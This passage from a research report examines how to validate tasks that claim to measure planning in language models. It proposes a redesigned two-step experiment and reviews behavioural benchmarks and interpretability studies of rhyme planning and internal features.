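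Some of the other low scores were weaker evidence of inability. GPT-4 averaged a perfect score on shortcut questions when simply asked to reason step by step, so its first score had understated what it could do. The experiments also showed only that the language models available in 2023 often failed to plan, which doesn't establish that language models in general are unable to.

Later results contradict the general claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of a large set of new planning problems even when the names were scrambled, and recent models play unfamiliar games efficiently without instructions. Newer models were trained differently, often with rewards for solving problems with written reasoning, so they may have acquired an ability that GPT-4 lacked. Their successes therefore don't show that GPT-4 had a hidden ability to plan. The 2023 conclusion still accurately describes how unreliably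 the models tested then planned when given only the question.

It may even hold for some newer models when they can't write before answering, since GPT-5.4 reached only seven steps on the simple star networks. Someone could test this by giving a current model CogEval's community graphs, once with written reasoning and once without.

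## What evidence would show that a task measures planning in a language model?

Running CogEval's community graphs on a current model would produce a new score, but researchers would still have to show that the score measures planning. Following Cronbach and Meehl, they could do this by testing predictions about the scores. For a planning task given to language models, four checks would catch most of the problems with existing scores:

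1. Run the task on artificial agents whose method is known, and see whether the scores separate those that plan from those that don't.
2. Give many language models several planning tasks along with tests of reading and recall, and see whether the planning tasks agree most with each other.
3. Vary how many steps a subject must look ahead while the text keeps the same length and wording.
4. See whether the scores predict success on long practical tasks.

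### Agents with a known method

Simulations are easy to run, and they show that a high score on the usual two-step measure is not enough to establish planning, since a learner following the four-row rule gets the highest possible score on CogBench's version. A researcher designing a new task should at least simulate a planner, a model-free learner, a successor representation and any simple rule that comes to mind. Each should complete as many trials as the language models will and be scored in the same way.

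Simulated agents work with numbers and don't read prompts, so the researcher could also train one small language model to follow the four-row rule and connect another to a path-finding program. If the scoring method can't distinguish these two, the researcher shouldn't use it on a model whose strategy is unknown. Passing this check rules out only the strategies that somebody thought to program.

### Agreement between tasks

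Scores on two tests can correlate because the tests measure the same ability or because they share a format. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed separating these explanations by measuring several abilities in several formats. Suppose a researcher gives 50 language models a planning task and a recall task, each once as a written log of trips and once as a grid of characters. If planning from the log correlates at 0.7 with planning from the grid and at 0.3 with recall from the log, the scores mostly reflect the ability. If the two correlations are swapped, the scores mostly reflect the format. Format could easily have that much effect, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better on mazes written as lists than on mazes drawn as grids.

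If a sample runs from very small models to very large ones, two scores that both rise with size will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models with more parameters were more model-based and also performed better on average across all seven CogBench experiments. It would be better to compare models of similar size and age, and to count a model and its retrained versions as one family.

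Scores on different kinds of task don't always rise together, so the check could still work. Wu and colleagues found that newer models improved steeply on tests of mathematics, science and coding, but much more slowly at matching people's commonsense judgements. On text experiments, the best model's answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while one half of the human data explained 93% of the variation in the other half.

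### A redesigned two-step experiment

With some changes, the two-step task could meet these conditions. A program would invent nonsense names for everything in each session, so that no name hints at a destination. Call the two options A and B. Option A leads to place C 70% of the time and to place D 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. C leads to E, where there are 8 coins, and D leads to F, where there are 2. The session has four stages:

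1. **Learning.** The subject makes 40 trips of its own, and a log records each one. Option A earns 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 coins on average and option B earns 3.8, so a subject that learns from reward will come to prefer A.
2. **New connections.** The experimenter puts the subject at C and then at D. It sees where each place now leads, but not how many coins are there. In half of the sessions the connections have swapped, so that C leads to F and D leads to E.
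3. **New rewards.** The experimenter puts the subject directly at E and then at F, where it sees the coins. In half of the sessions the amounts have swapped.
4. **Test.** The subject chooses once between A and B and receives no feedback.

To choose well, a planner has to combine three facts: where A usually leads, where that place leads now, and how many coins are there now. After the changes, it never sees all three in one trip. The table shows which option different subjects should choose at the test.

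| What changed | Planner | Stored values for A and B | Stored destinations for A and B | One step of looking ahead, then stored values | Switching after any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | A | A | A | A |
| Rewards | B | A | B | A | B |
| Connections | B | A | A | B | B |
| Both | A | A | B | B | B |

The learner with stored destinations is a successor representation, and it still has A recorded as leading to E. The one-step learner predicts that A leads to C and then looks up a stored value for C. It updated that value in the second stage, based on the old rewards, and seeing the coins at E and F does not update it again. The connections must therefore change before the rewards do.

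The session in which both have changed is the most useful. Option A now leads through C to F, which has 8 coins, so A is the better choice again. A subject that has noticed the changes but hasn't traced the route will tend to choose B. A subject that has noticed nothing will also choose A, so the experimenter needs all four kinds of session to interpret a subject's choices.

The differences are also large enough to detect. A planner that errs on 10% of its choices would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing B in ten or more of 20 sessions where both have changed. On the usual task, however, a planner is very hard to distinguish from the learner that guesses which planet is better.

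To vary the depth, the experimenter could extend each route to six places and let any of the later connections swap as well. Every trip would run to the end of its route, wherever the coins were, and the second stage would always list the same number of connections in shuffled order. The prompts would have the same length and wording except for the names of the two places with coins, but a choice could depend on either two connections or six.

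If a subject follows each connection correctly with probability p, and guesses once it has lost track, its chance of choosing correctly over d steps is

(1 + p^d) / 2.

With p = 0.95, the expected accuracy is 95% for two steps and 87% for six. Questions about a single fact, such as where C led most recently, should not get harder as the coins move further away. If they do, the model is probably misreading the text. The best current models may trace six steps without a mistake, especially if they can reason in writing, so testing them would require longer routes.

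People should also do the experiment, with the same information as the model. Wu and colleagues have made this easier with a format that turns one specification of an experiment into both a web page for people and a prompt for models.

Before they start, the experimenters should write down which results would count against planning. The clearest would be if the model answered the single-fact questions correctly but usually chose B when both the connections and the rewards had changed. Such a model has the facts it needs, but its choice doesn't follow from where the options lead. Choosing A in all four kinds of session would also count against planning. If the model chose like a planner only when the prompt named the two-step task, imitation would be a better explanation. A model that fails the single-fact questions hasn't understood the log, so its choices can't show whether it plans.

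### Predicting practical performance

Psychologists also check whether a score predicts what people do outside the laboratory. In one of CogBench's other experiments, the subject pumps up an imaginary balloon, which earns more with each pump but may burst. People who take more risks with the balloon also report taking more risks in life. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of external validity is "yet to be shown for LLMs". The models either never took a risk on the balloon task or always risked everything. Llama 2 and its chat version went to opposite extremes, yet earned about the same. It is hard to see what everyday behaviour such scores could predict.

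One possible yardstick for planning is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and how often a model succeeds at each. It then fits a curve to find the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

Newer models tend to have longer time horizons, so any score that improves with each generation of models will correlate with the horizons, even a score for spelling. A simple correlation between planning scores and horizons is therefore almost worthless as evidence that a task measures planning. Better evidence would be that, among models released at about the same time, those with higher planning scores have longer horizons, and that planning scores predict the horizons better than reading or recall scores do. This comparison needs precise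 measurements, which may be hard to get. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warns that METR's chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete.

A long task also may not require much planning. Someone might spend ten hours fixing a hundred small faults in a program, none of which affects the others. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Few tasks require efficient use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. An agent that can retry without penalty has less reason to think ahead, so METR's tasks may understate the value of planning. Tasks with a fixed budget or irreversible steps would measure planning better.

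There is also some doubt about how well time horizons reflect practical work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark suggests. One of METR's aims is to better understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities (*Progress Report*, 2025). A planning score that predicted time horizons would therefore be useful, but it would be predicting another benchmark rather than practical success.

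### Signals inside a model

All four checks rely on a model's answers. With models whose weights are public, researchers can also examine the activity inside the network. The simplest method is to train a small program, called a probe, to read information from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes the series 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict the model's later outputs, although continuing the series requires no planning. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to alter that information inside the network and see whether the model behaves differently.

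Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3 70B on a version of the two-step task. Llama chose left or right to reach one of two states, chose again, and then received a reward. In the basic version, each choice always had the same result. The researchers trained a second network to break Llama's activity down into simpler components, called features. One feature rose and fell with the prediction errors of a simulated model-free learner (r = 0.58). When they switched it off, Llama did significantly worse and its choices became less like the learner's. Switching off the least related feature in the same layer did not make its choices less like the learner's.

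The feature therefore affected Llama's behaviour, but this is not evidence of planning. Model-free learners rely on prediction errors, but a planner could also use them to learn how much each state is worth. Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's choices with those of three simple learners, none of which planned. The learner that took later rewards into account fit best, with an error of 2,729, compared with 2,864 for one that used only immediate rewards and 5,745 for one that repeated its past choices. When the results of each choice are fixed, a planner soon makes the same choices as a good model-free learner, so the fit can't distinguish between them.

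Another of their experiments fits less well with the view that Llama plans. They gave Llama a random walk through a network of 15 items in three clusters, much like CogEval's community graphs. Llama's features matched a successor representation (r = 0.62) better than they matched a table of which items followed which (r = 0.49). Switching off a related feature cut Llama's accuracy at predicting the next item from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible accuracy was about 25%, because each item could lead to about four others. If Llama stores such networks as predictions of where each item leads in the long run, it could answer some questions about routes by looking up those predictions.

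In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) studied a different ability. A model saw one of four nonsense words and answered "left" or "right". From time to time, without warning, all four correct answers reversed. For example, "baf" might have meant left and "teq" right. A subject that has understood the rule and discovers that "baf" now means right should answer left the next time it sees "teq". People did this more often than the models. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Zeng and Wang excluded anyone who scored below 80% overall, while a model only had to beat chance on the trials just before each reversal.

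The researchers measured how the network's activity for each word differed between the two rules. In sessions where a model inferred the reversal, the differences for the four words pointed in more similar directions, as if the network represented the current rule separately from the word. The researchers then retrained models to make these directions parallel, without training the models to give correct answers. The share of sessions with successful inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Retraining the lower layers alone had little effect, while retraining the middle or higher layers helped much more.

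Zeng and Wang thus both detected and altered the representation, but they altered it by retraining the network, which is less precise than changing its activity during a session because retraining can change other things too. The retraining also sorted the trials by the rule actually in force, so the models may have learned to track the rule in some other way. The task involves no looking ahead, since each answer earns its reward immediately. It tests whether a model can infer a hidden rule, which resembles guessing which planet is better more than it resembles planning a trip.

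### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Better evidence of looking ahead comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that features representing two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the ending changed. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

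Evidence of planning should show that a model both chooses an ending early and prepares for it. Hanna and Ameisen require that the model's representation of the ending cause this preparation. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test and classifies a feature as improvisation if it has an effect only just before the word appears. In a small example of preparation, a model completing a sentence about someone who handles financial records has to write "an" before "accountant". In Qwen-3 14B, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that made "an" more likely, and switching such features off made the model worse at choosing "an". When the Qwen-3 models wrote rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme ahead of time but seldom planned far ahead.

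In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found that 23 open models prepare for rhymes. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity near the end of a line between lines with two different rhyme sounds, then added 1.5 times that difference at a single position. Before this change, Gemma 2 9B continued one poem with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Afterward, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing the words before the rhyme to suit the new ending.

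The position of the change matters, though, because altering activity at the last word of the first line may be like replacing that word. The model could then refer back to the new sound when it needed a rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested that word and the line break after it separately. In large Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines used the other poem's rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, although the same replacement at the rhyme word worked well. Only Gemma seems to have relied on the rhyme information at the line break.

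Jacopin looked for the effect in four small models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all the activity at the line break produced the intended rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on the original finding's scope, not a refutation, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that some models choose an ending early and write towards it. If words count as actions, this is a modest form of planning. But the experiments don't show that any of the tasks adapted from animal and human research measure planning in a model, because writing a rhyme doesn't require predicting how an environment will respond. A model could plan its rhymes and still follow the four-row rule on the two-step task.

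### Could behaviour alone be enough?

The rhyming experiments also provide one of the best arguments for examining a model's internal computation. Gemma, Qwen and Llama can all complete a couplet, so a test that scored only their rhymes would not distinguish them. Yet Gemma moves the information it needs for the rhyme to the line break, while the other two keep referring back to the rhyme word. This report defines planning as a way of arriving at a choice, so no number of correct choices can establish that a model plans, because another method could always produce them.

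That argument is convincing for a narrow test such as the usual two-step task, but it gets weaker as the tests become more varied. The longer version of the redesigned experiment has 12 places, and a program can assign their names in 12! (about 479 million) ways, even without changing the connections or rewards. A model that chooses correctly in new sessions is very unlikely to have memorised them. It has to combine the connections in the log, and any procedure that does this reliably is working out where the options lead, even if it works backwards from the coins. Someone who still denied that the model planned would have to name a shortcut that worked across all of these sessions. Psychologists have generally made the same kind of argument about people.

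Evidence from inside a model can mislead too. Jacopin found that even randomly chosen features usually had their largest effect at the last position in the prompt, so finding a single effective position doesn't show that the model makes its decision there. The search could also have missed a plan, because it covered only features that directly promote a rhyming word. Outside researchers usually can't examine the internals of the leading commercial models, so they must largely rely on behaviour for those.

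Varied behavioural tests therefore seem sufficient to show that a model can plan in a given kind of environment, provided the tests can distinguish planning from the known alternatives. Evidence from inside the model is most valuable when a shortcut might still explain its choices, or when the question is how it plans.

With an open model, researchers could combine both approaches in the redesigned experiment. They could look for the activity that represents "C now leads to F" and replace it with activity from a session in which C leads to E. If the model works out where its options lead, its choice between A and B should change. Replacing the activity for a connection beyond the coins should not affect the choice.
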